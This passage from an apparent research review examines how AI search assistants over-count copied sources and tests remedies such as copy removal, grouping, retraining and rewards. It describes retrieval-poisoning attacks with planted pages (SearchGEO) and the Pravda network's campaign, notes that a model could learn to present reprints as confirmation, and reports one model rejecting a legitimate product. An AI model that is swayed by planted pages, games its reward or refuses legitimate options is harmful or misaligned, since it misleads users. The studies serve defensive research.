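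The samples are small, and the 95% interval for the first figure runs from 14% to 26%. A language model did the labelling. Two people who rechecked 60 questions confirmed nearly all the repeats it had found but also found others it had missed, so the real shares may be closer to a third. Repetition was most common in financial reports, where it affected 14 of 26 questions in a pooled sample that included an earlier pilot.

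A figure repeated in an annual report still comes from one source, but the repetition can mislead a researcher who wants to know which passage a model used. Yuan and colleagues took 32 questions about repeated facts that GPT-6.1 Sol had answered correctly. The model still answered 94% of them correctly when they hid the marked location, but 53% when they hid every known location. Naphade's test of models' explanations, which removed one document at a time, could have had the same problem, because removing one of two matching documents may change nothing even if the model relied on what both contained.

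### How many sources an answer cites

Audits of deployed assistants mostly count citations, which is easier than tracing where the cited pages got their information. Four audits from 2026 show that the counts vary widely. *Synthetic Sources?* compared four assistants, and *Scoring With the Engine* compared four on 15 prompts. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* covered Chinese as well as Western platforms, and *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* tested models on news questions.

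| Audit | Fewest citations per answer | Most citations per answer |
|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Sources?* | Gemini, 7.3 | ChatGPT, 14.7 |
| *Scoring With the Engine* | Copilot, 4.5 | ChatGPT, 17.8 |
| *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* | Qwen, 6.5 | Grok, 52.2 |
| *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* | GPT-4o-mini, 1.3 | Gemini 3 Flash, 4.0 |

The audits used different questions and counting rules, so rows from different audits cannot be compared. Even within one audit, an assistant may list more links because its designers chose to display more, not because it found more evidence.

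More citations do not reliably come with better answers either. On news questions, how often a model cited sources was a poor predictor of its accuracy. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,481 medical questions and found that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, cited an average of 8.5 sources when they cited any. But 327 summaries cited none, and these tended to answer the longer, more complex and riskier questions.

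Some audits also count websites. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) concludes that an answer can show several references without drawing on a broad range of sources. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* found that a few sites received much of the attention and that some Chinese assistants favoured their owners' sites. Baidu's Wenxin gave 24.4% of its citations to Baidu domains, nearly 14 times the study's baseline.

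The number of websites is still a poor measure of independence. Three newspapers that reprint one AP story count as three websites, and a single platform can host posts by people who wrote independently. A user who checks one assistant against another has the same problem. In *Scoring With the Engine*, two assistants given the same prompt usually cited entirely different pages. Those pages could still be reprints of the same story, so they are not necessarily separate confirmation.

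### How many of the cited sources are independent

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) audis 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant run by Tencent, where some of the researchers work. They had access to the pages Yuanbao retrieved as well as its answers, so they could check whether the cited pages traced back to separate origins. All 256 answers had already passed the service's own check for correctness.

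In 85 of the answers (33.2%), the main claim had citations to several web addresses that did not lead back to at least two independent origins. Another 23 answers had no valid citation, and four relied on one page. That leaves 229 answers that cited at least two supporting pages, and about 37% of these had only one origin. Such answers would get full marks on a test that checks only whether each cited page supports the claim.

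These answers were not necessarily misleading. If every page a search returns is based on one press release, the assistant has no independent evidence to cite, and it does nothing wrong by listing three of the pages. But it misleads the user if it presents them as three independent confirmations.

The audit checked only 90 of the answers for overstated agreement. It applied its checks in a fixed order and stopped checking each answer at its first failure, so the 85 answers with one origin never reached this check. Nine of the 90 failed, but that count combines answers that overstated agreement with answers that understated it. It therefore doesn't show how often Yuanbao described one source as broad agreement, which is the error that would matter most to a user.

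In 32 answers, Yuanbao also failed to mention that the retrieved pages disagreed. Over-counting could explain this if several copies on one side outweighed a single page on the other, but the published counts do not show how many pages were on each side.

The data come from one service, so the results may not hold for other assistants. Zhao and colleagues call the answers production data but also say the answers came from logged training runs, so they may differ from what ordinary users saw. The sample also excluded answers that had failed the correctness check. It therefore shows how often correct answers depend on one origin, but it can't show how often copies lead the assistant to a wrong answer.

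### Pages published to influence an answer

The copying described so far is a side effect of how publishing works. A company or government can also publish many pages that make the same claim, hoping an assistant will adopt it.

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested 13 models with SearchGEO, a simulated search engine that mixes invented pages with real results. The models answered 44 questions on health, finance, law and consumer technology. An attack succeeded if the model recommended the product or service that the invented pages promoted.

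Across all attack types, the success rate ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The table shows how the rate depended on what the invented pages looked like.

| Invented pages among the ten results | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| One page that appears to come from an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages of different types that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% |
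| An institution's page, a review that cites it and a post that cites both | 37.2% | 65.9% |

In the last row, the references show that the review and the post both rely on the institution's page. A reader who followed them would give the three pages less weight than three separate findings. Most of the models did the opposite, and on average they were more likely to accept the recommendation than when three pages agreed without citing each other. The comparison is not exact, because the pages differed in more than their references, and a reviewer who cites an institution may also seem to have tried the product.

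Chen and colleagues then varied the number of pages for Gemini 3 Flash alone. With one, two and three different pages, the attack succeeded 39%, 55% and 77% of the time. Repeating the same institution's page two or three times, or moving the invented pages up or down the list, made almost no difference.

So the model responded to the number of apparent sources and ignored plain repetition. That is better than the older models in Schuster and colleagues' study, which could be swayed by a second copy under the same name. But it offers little protection against someone who can publish three pages that look unrelated. The model wrongly treated pages of different types as having different origins. It had no information showing that they belonged to one campaign, and it would have been right to give them more weight if they had been independent.

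These rates are weak evidence of how often such campaigns work on the public. Chen and colleagues used stored search results and did not test live products. They also assumed that the invented pages had already reached the top ten, which may be the hardest part of such a campaign.

A model that strongly resists invented content can also reject real products. In a separate test, models answered ten requests about add-ons for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that users run themselves. When the search results included invented pages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the invented add-on every time. But when the results included none, it denied that OpenClaw or its add-ons were a legitimate option in eight of the ten cases. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten requests sensibly without invented pages, but recommended the invented add-on all ten times with them.

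### The Pravda network: volume or a lack of competition?

The best-known real campaign involves the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the company NewsGuard found that the sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. A false story on dozens of these sites can therefore have a single source. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites an estimate that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024.

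NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the pro-Russian Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in about a third of their answers, according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*. NewsGuard took this as a sign that the network was "grooming" language models by flooding the web with text so that the models would absorb its claims.

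Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disagreed. They tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites, according to a summary by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). In Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*, the researchers added that most of these references debunked the claim, and that the references were concentrated in questions that mainstream outlets had barely covered. They concluded that the chatbots had encountered *data voids*, topics on which a search finds few credible pages.

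Both audits could be right despite the gap between 33% and 5%. NewsGuard chose stories it knew the network had promoted, and different questions could easily produce a different rate. Both audits also used few prompts.

The clustering in poorly covered topics is the main evidence for the data-void explanation, but a model that counted pages would produce the same pattern. Suppose a search always returns three pages from the network. If only one credible page exists, the network supplies three of the four results, and a model that follows the majority would repeat the false story. If seven credible pages exist, the network supplies three of ten, and the model would reject the story.

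A lack of competing pages does not rule out manipulation. *What You See Is Not What AI Gets* (2026) is right to define the two separately, but they can also work together. Lawfare argues that once fringe outlets have repeated a story's particular terms widely enough, they fill the gap themselves. *Talking points*, an investigation by Maristany de las Casas (2025) for the research group ISD, describes earlier findings that states may deliberately target topics with few legitimate sources. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) adds that people can create such gaps on purpose.

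#### What would tell them apart

An experimenter would need to vary the number of false pages and the number of credible pages independently. If the data-void explanation is correct, an assistant reading about a topic with no credible pages should repeat the false story about as often after one false page as after ten. Adding one good rebuttal should greatly reduce that rate, however many false pages remain. If the model gives weight to the number of pages, it should repeat the story more often after ten false pages than after one, even when the number of rebuttals stays the same.

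The laboratory studies suggest that whether repetition itself persuades depends on the model. Metales and colleagues' prompts contained no rebuttals, and three copies still persuaded Llama 3.2 and phi4 far more often than one report did, so a lack of competing sources cannot explain the difference. Kawada and Kellis, however, found that eight identical messages moved their models little more than one did. SearchGEO kept real search results in the list beside the invented pages, but those results may not have mentioned the promoted product. If so, the invented pages were the only results about it.

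Volume could also affect which pages the search returns. A network that publishes millions of articles is more likely to have at least one page among the results for an obscure question. The model might then repeat a claim from that one page, without giving any weight to the number of copies. In that case, teaching the model to discount copies would not help, and the search step would need fixing instead.

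A researcher has to know which pages the assistant retrieved to separate this effect from over-counting. The researcher could then remove all but one of the network's pages and ask the same model again. If the answer stayed the same, the copies had contributed nothing beyond getting a page into the results.

### What outside audits cannot see

*Scoring With the Engine* notes that outside researchers cannot observe an assistant's search queries, the pages it considered, how it reordered them or the text it gave the model. Some products reveal more than others. *Ask Again* (2026) found that Gemini does not report its search queries and that Perplexity shows sources without marking which ones it cited.

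Visible citations don't reliably show how many pages an assistant used. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) describes an audit by Strauss and co-authors that distinguished the pages an assistant appeared to have visited from those it cited. An answer with one citation may draw on ten copies of the same text, and the number of citations can also exceed the number of pages used.

*Ask Again* also compared ChatGPT's answers to the same question asked repeatedly, using a score for how closely two ranked lists agree. The average score was 0.82 out of 1 when two answers used the same search query and cited the same websites, and 0.77 when they used the same query but cited different websites. The difference is small, perhaps because the different websites carried the same information or because the citations had little to do with what decided the answer.

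Assistants may also remove duplicates before the model reads them. If an audit finds that extra copies do not change an assistant's answers, the model may have recognised the copies, or it may never have received them. If it never received them, copies could still change its answers in another product that does not remove duplicates.

Products also change between audits. In the UTS article's informal test in November 2025, which used two prompts based on NewsGuard's false stories, ChatGPT and Copilot rejected both stories and linked to fact-checks. Even if a large test showed an improvement since NewsGuard's audit, the cause could be a newer model, a block on the network's websites or the arrival of fact-checks in the search results. Only the last would support the data-void explanation.

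Developers could settle some of these questions by publishing what they do. The developers of TildeOpen, an openly documented language model, say they removed the Pravda network's domains from its training data, and believe no developer had filtered state propaganda in this way before. A search assistant built on the model could still retrieve the same pages from the live web.

The Yuanbao audit gives an idea of what fuller access would allow. Its records contain each question, the retrieved pages, the answer and the links between them, and the researchers have used them to get other models to write new answers from the same pages. Rerunning the records with all but one of the copies removed would show how many of Yuanbao's answers depend on repetition. Even complete records would not reveal every shared origin, because identical pages can have different lineages, as Liu and colleagues proved.

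## Tests of remedies: removing copies, grouping reports and retraining

To stop a model from over-counting, a developer can remove copies before the model reads them, group the reports that share a source, or retrain the model. Adding an instruction to the prompt is easier, but its effect depends on the model. Telling Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to count each source once made them less accurate when a source's reports were partly independent. An instruction to group papers by clinical trial corrected GPT-5.5's over-counting but not Qwen3-4B's.

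### Removing copies before the model reads them

Metales and colleagues tested copy removal in a simulated news stream containing 500 true claims and 171 false ones. A judge decided which claims a small model should learn. Half of the true claims had one independent source, and the rest had two or three. In the basic attack, one outlet published a false claim and ten others reprinted it word for word.

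The judge saw either every report of a claim so far or only the earliest report from each *chain*, a group of reports that a detector had linked as copies. The table shows the percentage of claims each judge accepted, averaged over three runs.

| Judge | Copied lies, all reports | Copied lies, one per chain | True claims, all reports | True claims, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 56 | 35 | 28 | 24 |
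| phi4 | 57 | 33 | 51 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75 | 65 | 85 | 84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63 | 47 | 69 | 67 |

Removing copies cut acceptance of copied lies by 10 to 24 percentage points and acceptance of true claims by at most 4.2 points. It made the least difference to Gemini Flash because that model usually accepted a claim after one report, and removing copies always leaves the first report in place.

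Many lies still got through, partly because the detector catches only 92% of lightly edited reprints. If it misses each copy independently of the others, it finds all ten with probability 0.92^10, or about 0.43. The probability that it misses at least one is therefore

1 − 0.92^10 ≈ 0.57

Each copy the detector misses looks like a new source. With 20 copies the probability would be 0.81, so an attacker benefits from publishing more copies even though the detector catches nearly all of them.

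This weakness is worst for rules that only count chains or reports. A rule that accepted any claim with two chains accepted 57% of the copied lies, as expected from the arithmetic, and rejected the half of the true claims that had a single source. A rule that required three reports accepted every copied lie but only a quarter of the true claims. When phi4 was given one report per chain, it accepted as many true claims as the two-chain rule but only 33% of the copied lies.

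### Recognising reworded copies

The detector compares wording, so it linked none of the copies that a language model had rewritten. Metales and colleagues therefore built a second one, the *entity-novelty test*. A rewrite usually keeps the names, numbers and quotations of the original, while a reporter who covers the same event separately tends to bring in new ones. The program lists these items in both articles and calculates

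novelty = items found only in the later article / all items in the later article

The program treats the later article as a copy if its novelty is below 0.4. If the later article contains ten items and eight of them appear in the earlier one, its novelty is 0.2, so the program links the two. If only three appear in the earlier one, its novelty is 0.7, so the program counts it as a new source.

The test detected 91% of phi4's rewrites, 90% of Gemini Flash's and 81% of Llama 3.2's. It wrongly linked one of 100 pairs of independent reports. It detected 74% of phi4's rewrites when phi4 was instructed to add invented names, figures and quotations.

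The test was much worse at detecting the journalists' rewrites described earlier than machine rewrites, recognising only 17% of the pairs that shared a source. Journalists who rework a press release often add names and figures, so the article looks new even if its main claim comes entirely from the release. The median novelty of the pairs that shared a source was 0.57, not far below the 0.68 for independent pairs. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would catch 30% of the pairs that shared a source, but would also merge five of the 100 independent pairs.

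It also ignores what an article says about the people it names. "The minister confirmed" and "the minister denied" contain the same items, so the program could discard a denial as a copy of the report it contradicts.

Both detectors also miss colluding sources, in this case because each outlet writes its own article and there is no copy to find. A detector could merge these articles only if it misclassified them as copies.

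#### A test on real articles

Metales and colleagues then inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and ran both detectors on them. The judges still read only the outlet's name and the sentence with the claim. The table gives the percentage of claims the judges accepted.

| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
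| Lies in reprints | 57 | 9 | 56 | 7 |
| Lies in rewrites | 67 | 14 | 62 | 9 |
| Lies in rewrites with invented details | 67 | 34 | 62 | 25 |
| Lies from two colluding sources | 62 | 61 | 30 | 30 |
| True claims | 51 | 49 | 34 | 24 |

These results are much better than the simulation's. The first row is too favorable, because the wording detector itself selected the reprints used in the test. The rewrites don't have this problem, and their results were better than the simulation's partly because the detector's misses were not independent. In 20 sets of ten plain rewrites, the entity-novelty test missed 6% of the copies. If the misses had been independent, 46% of the sets would have had at least one missed copy, but only 15% did. Whether the test missed a rewrite seems to have depended mostly on the original article, though 20 sets from one rewriting model are not enough to show that other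 attackers would do no better.

Removing copies lowered the share of true claims that phi4 accepted by 2.4 percentage points and the share that Llama accepted by 10. True stories also circulate as reprints, and Llama had accepted some of them only because they were repeated. Removing copies doesn't make a model that relies on repetition better at assessing a single report. It can also make the result worse if the lies come from colluding sources. In that case, the share of lies among the claims Llama accepted rose from 23% to 30%, because it accepted fewer true claims but just as many false ones.

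### Grouping reports without discarding them

Keeping only the earliest report also discards anything that later reports from the same source add. Liu and colleagues instead propose using software to group all the passages from one source into a single record and delete only exact repeats. In their tests, a record with four different passages from one document influenced models 3 to 30 points more than a record with only one of them.

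The main experiment measured the effect of software grouping passages wrongly. Liu and colleagues presented four 40-word passages from one document either as one record or as four. They did the same with four passages that each came from a different document. Only the boundaries between records changed, not the words or their order.

Across four small open-weight models and two sets of contested claims, splitting one document's record raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging four documents into one record lowered the probability of the answer they supported by 9 to 32 points. The table gives the results for 138 questions with web pages as evidence, along with the results of a stricter version of the test.

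| Model | Gain from splitting one source | Loss from merging four sources | Gain from splitting, matched layout | Loss from merging, matched layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 25.2 | 24.7 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.4 | 31.6 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 10.3 | 10.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.2 | 26.7 | 3.2 | 1.5 |

In the first layout, each extra record also added a header and a number. In the matched layout, both versions of the prompt had the same six numbered slots and the same length. The 160 words either filled one slot, leaving three empty, or were split equally across four. The effects kept their direction in every comparison, including those with the other set of claims, but none exceeded 13.3 points. Much of the original effect therefore probably came from the extra headers and numbers. A working system would normally add these too, so the larger figures better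 indicate what a grouping mistake would do in practice.

#### Why bad grouping can be worse than none

Suppose three reprints of one wire story support a claim and three independent reports contradict it. Each original report is 65% reliable, and the reader starts at even odds. A reader who correctly counts the reprints as one report gives the claim a probability of 0.22, while a reader who counts all six reports separately gives it 0.5.

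Suppose a program fails to link the reprints, perhaps because editors have reworked them, and merges the independent reports because they use similar phrases. The count becomes three for and one against, and the probability rises to 0.78. Both the correct and incorrect groupings contain four groups, so a developer who checked only the number of groups would miss the error. Liu and colleagues prove that this number alone does not determine what the evidence supports, because it does not show which reports belong together.

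They also prove that if no group can shift the total evidence by more than a fixed amount, a wrong grouping can change the total by at most that amount times the number of groups that appear in one grouping but not the other. This limit applies to the evidence that the software passes on, but a model may still respond to that evidence in unexpected ways.

A second experiment showed this with invented products. Liu and colleagues took four texts in different genres, all based on one advertising brief, and split them into separate records. The texts gained 10 to 27 points of influence in three models and lost 4 in Mistral-7B. On average, Qwen3-8B gave four independent product tests slightly less weight in separate records than in one merged record, but the effect depended on order. Separating the tests raised their influence by 41 points in one order and lowered it by 50 in the reverse order.

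Two programs that compare wording failed to group any of the advertising texts. A third, which compares sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), grouped all of them correctly and kept the independent tests apart. But these texts came from regular templates, and news articles are harder to group. Metales and colleagues tried embedding programs on news, with the threshold set to flag 5% of comparison articles. The programs caught 46% to 75% of phi4's rewrites, compared with 91% for entity novelty. They also gave independent reports of an event similarity scores nearly as high as those of rewrites of the original article.

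There are still good reasons to group reports by origin outside the model. Liu and colleagues gave three small models a map of which records shared an origin and asked which of two answers had more distinct origins. The models were right 49% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing. The influence of copies reached 52 points, and a prompt rule to count each source once never reduced it by more than 11 points. When software correctly removed the copies, the prompt became identical to one that had never contained them, so they could not affect any model.

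### Retraining a model to ignore repeats

Schuster and colleagues changed the model instead of its input. They used Gemma-3-4B, one of the models that had switched from the government office's answer to the social media user's after seeing the user's table twice. They kept one copy of the model unchanged as a *teacher* and trained a second copy, the *student*, by adjusting a small set of added weights.

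Each training example consisted of two prompts about the same disagreement, one with each table once and one with a table repeated. The student learned to minimise

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repeat, student without repeat) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repeat, student with repeat)

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The first term keeps the student's ordinary answers close to the teacher's. The second penalises the student if a repeated table moves its answer away from the teacher's answer without the repeat.

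The training data used only newspapers and private people as sources, while the test used government offices and social media users. The retrained model also had a prompt to consider credibility. The next table shows the results in percentage points, averaged over seven training runs.

| Comparison | Preference for the government office, before → after | Effect of a repeat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
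| Government office and no source | 29.6 → 21.5 | 45.9 → 9.6 |
| Government office and social media user | 3.4 → 9.1 | 33.2 → 7.2 |

The first row shows that the method reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2% while preserving 72.5% of the original preference. The remaining effect was small enough that a repeat should no longer reverse the average preference in either comparison. This improves on prompting alone, which had restored the original ranking only in the largest Llama model.

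The student model's training included repeats under the same source's name, but no second reports with new evidence. After training, the effect of two identical tables under two users' names was closer to that of one table with both names above it. This is an improvement only if one user copied the other. The test doesn't specify whether that happened, so it can't show whether the method replaces over-counting copies with under-counting independent reports.

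The student also keeps the teacher's preferences, good or bad. Schuster and colleagues concede that deleting duplicates would have worked in their simple setting. They argue that duplicates are harder to find in real collections, and that a system should not delete them without considering their source. If two offices independently published the same table, a program that ignored their names would treat the tables as duplicates.

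### Training a model to use the lineage

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini on both copies of earlier reports and new evidence. Each prompt contained reports about a yes-or-no question, each source's record of right and wrong measurements, and links showing which reports only relayed others. With this information, Bayes' rule gives an exact probability for each answer.

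The method, Latent Quotient Evidence Training (LQET), compares the model's answers to several versions of each case. If a version only adds relayed reports, training penalises any change in the model's log-odds. If a version adds a new observation, training penalises any difference between the model's change in log-odds and the correct change, however many relayed reports came before the observation. Huang and colleagues compared LQET with ordinary training on correct probabilities for the same cases.

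| Measure | Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | Qwen3-4B, LQET | Phi-4-mini, ordinary training | Phi-4-mini, LQET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift after eight relays, in log-odds | 1.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| Typical error in the response to new evidence, in log-odds | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Distinction between a copy and a new report (1 is correct) | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

A shift of 1.01 would move a belief from 50% to 73%, and a shift of 0.09 would move it to 52%. LQET reduced the shift by 89% to 91% and reduced the error in response to new evidence by 41% to 44%.

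The last row is the most informative, because a model could resist copies by ignoring everything it reads. For this measure, Huang and colleagues kept each report's author and stated result the same and changed only whether the prompt called the report a relay or a new observation. After ordinary training, the models could barely tell the two apart, even though that training used correct probabilities. LQET taught them most of the distinction.

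Some of LQET's gain may come from having more training material, since it used 13 versions of each case and ordinary training used seven. Its advantage was also smaller when the starting probabilities and the sources' track records differed from those in training. The cases are artificial, and every prompt stated the lineage truthfully. Huang and colleagues treat finding the lineage as a separate problem. A model that has learned to rely on stated lineage would presumably rely on it even when it is false, so a forged "new observation" label might mislead a trained model more easily than an untrained one.

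### Rewarding answers that cite independent sources

The remedies so far change how much copies influence an answer. Zhao and colleagues instead trained *reward models*, which score a search assistant's answers so that further training can favour the better ones. The reward model applies the checks from their Yuanbao audit in order, and the score shows where an answer first fails:

- An answer with no valid citation for its main claim scores 1.
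- An answer with only one supporting source scores 2.
- An answer whose several sources lack two independent origins scores 3.
- An answer that misses a disagreement between its sources scores 4.
- An answer that handles agreement or disagreement badly scores 5 or 6, and one that passes every check scores 7.

A reward model with 4 billion parameters gave the exact score for 83.9% of 1,160 test answers, up from 38.3% before training. Zhao and colleagues then used it to train Qwen3-8B to write answers from fixed sets of retrieved pages. On 512 questions, the average score rose from 2.83 to 4.19, according to a judge that had not supplied the reward.

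Much of this gain has little to do with independence. The number of answers scoring 1 fell from 186 to 20, while the number scoring 3 rose from 123 to 172. Among answers that cited at least two supporting sources, the share whose sources had independent origins rose only from about 57% to 65%. The reward also did not depend on whether an answer was true.

The scale also creates a questionable incentive, because an answer that cites one page scores 2, but adding a reprint of that page raises its score to 3. If every retrieved page comes from one press release, no honest answer can score above 3, even one that plainly tells the user there is a single source. Zhao and colleagues examine such questions separately, because a score above 3 on them means that the judge made a mistake or the model has learned to present reprints as confirmation. A better reward would give full marks to an answer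 that accurately describes how little independent evidence the search found.

### What each remedy must know in advance

The remedies differ most in how much they need to know about lineage, and when they need it.

| Remedy | Lineage it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Copy removal, as in Metales and colleagues | Which incoming reports are copies | Misses journalists' rewrites and collusion, and can discard new details |
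| Grouping, as in Liu and colleagues | Which incoming reports share a source | Wrong groups can reverse the balance of evidence |
| Retraining on repeats, as in Schuster and colleagues | Which training examples contain repeats, but nothing during use | May discount independent reports that look alike |
| Training on lineage, as in Huang and colleagues | Links between reports, both in training and during use | Depends on links that are complete and true |
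| Rewarding independence, as in Zhao and colleagues | Which pages share an origin in the training examples | Can reward an extra copy, and cannot see hidden origins |

Of the five remedies, only retraining on repeats requires no information or judgement about where each report came from once the developer has the training examples. It works by teaching the model to treat similar reports alike, so the model can't distinguish two reporters who independently wrote the same sentence from one reporter and a copyist.

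Even a complete record of where each report came from doesn't determine how much weight a source's later reports deserve. Removing copies gives those reports no weight, while grouping keeps their contents but leaves the weighting to the model. The LQET prompts add the information needed to weigh them by marking each new observation and giving its source's track record.

Engineers who combine sensor readings face the same problem when they don't know how the sensors' errors are related. Shao and colleagues point to covariance intersection, a method that avoids overstating the certainty of the combined estimate when the correlation is unknown. It gives up some of the information in the readings, accepting over-discounting to prevent over-counting. That may suit an assistant that decides whether to publish an accusation better than one that warns of a medical risk.

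The most practical way to start grouping reports is to use existing records of where they came from. Trial registration numbers, for example, identify medical papers about the same trial. For news, Metales and colleagues suggest using agency credits, ownership registers, publication times and shared errors. These clues can mislead, since an ownership register would also link two reporters who work for the same owner but investigated separately.
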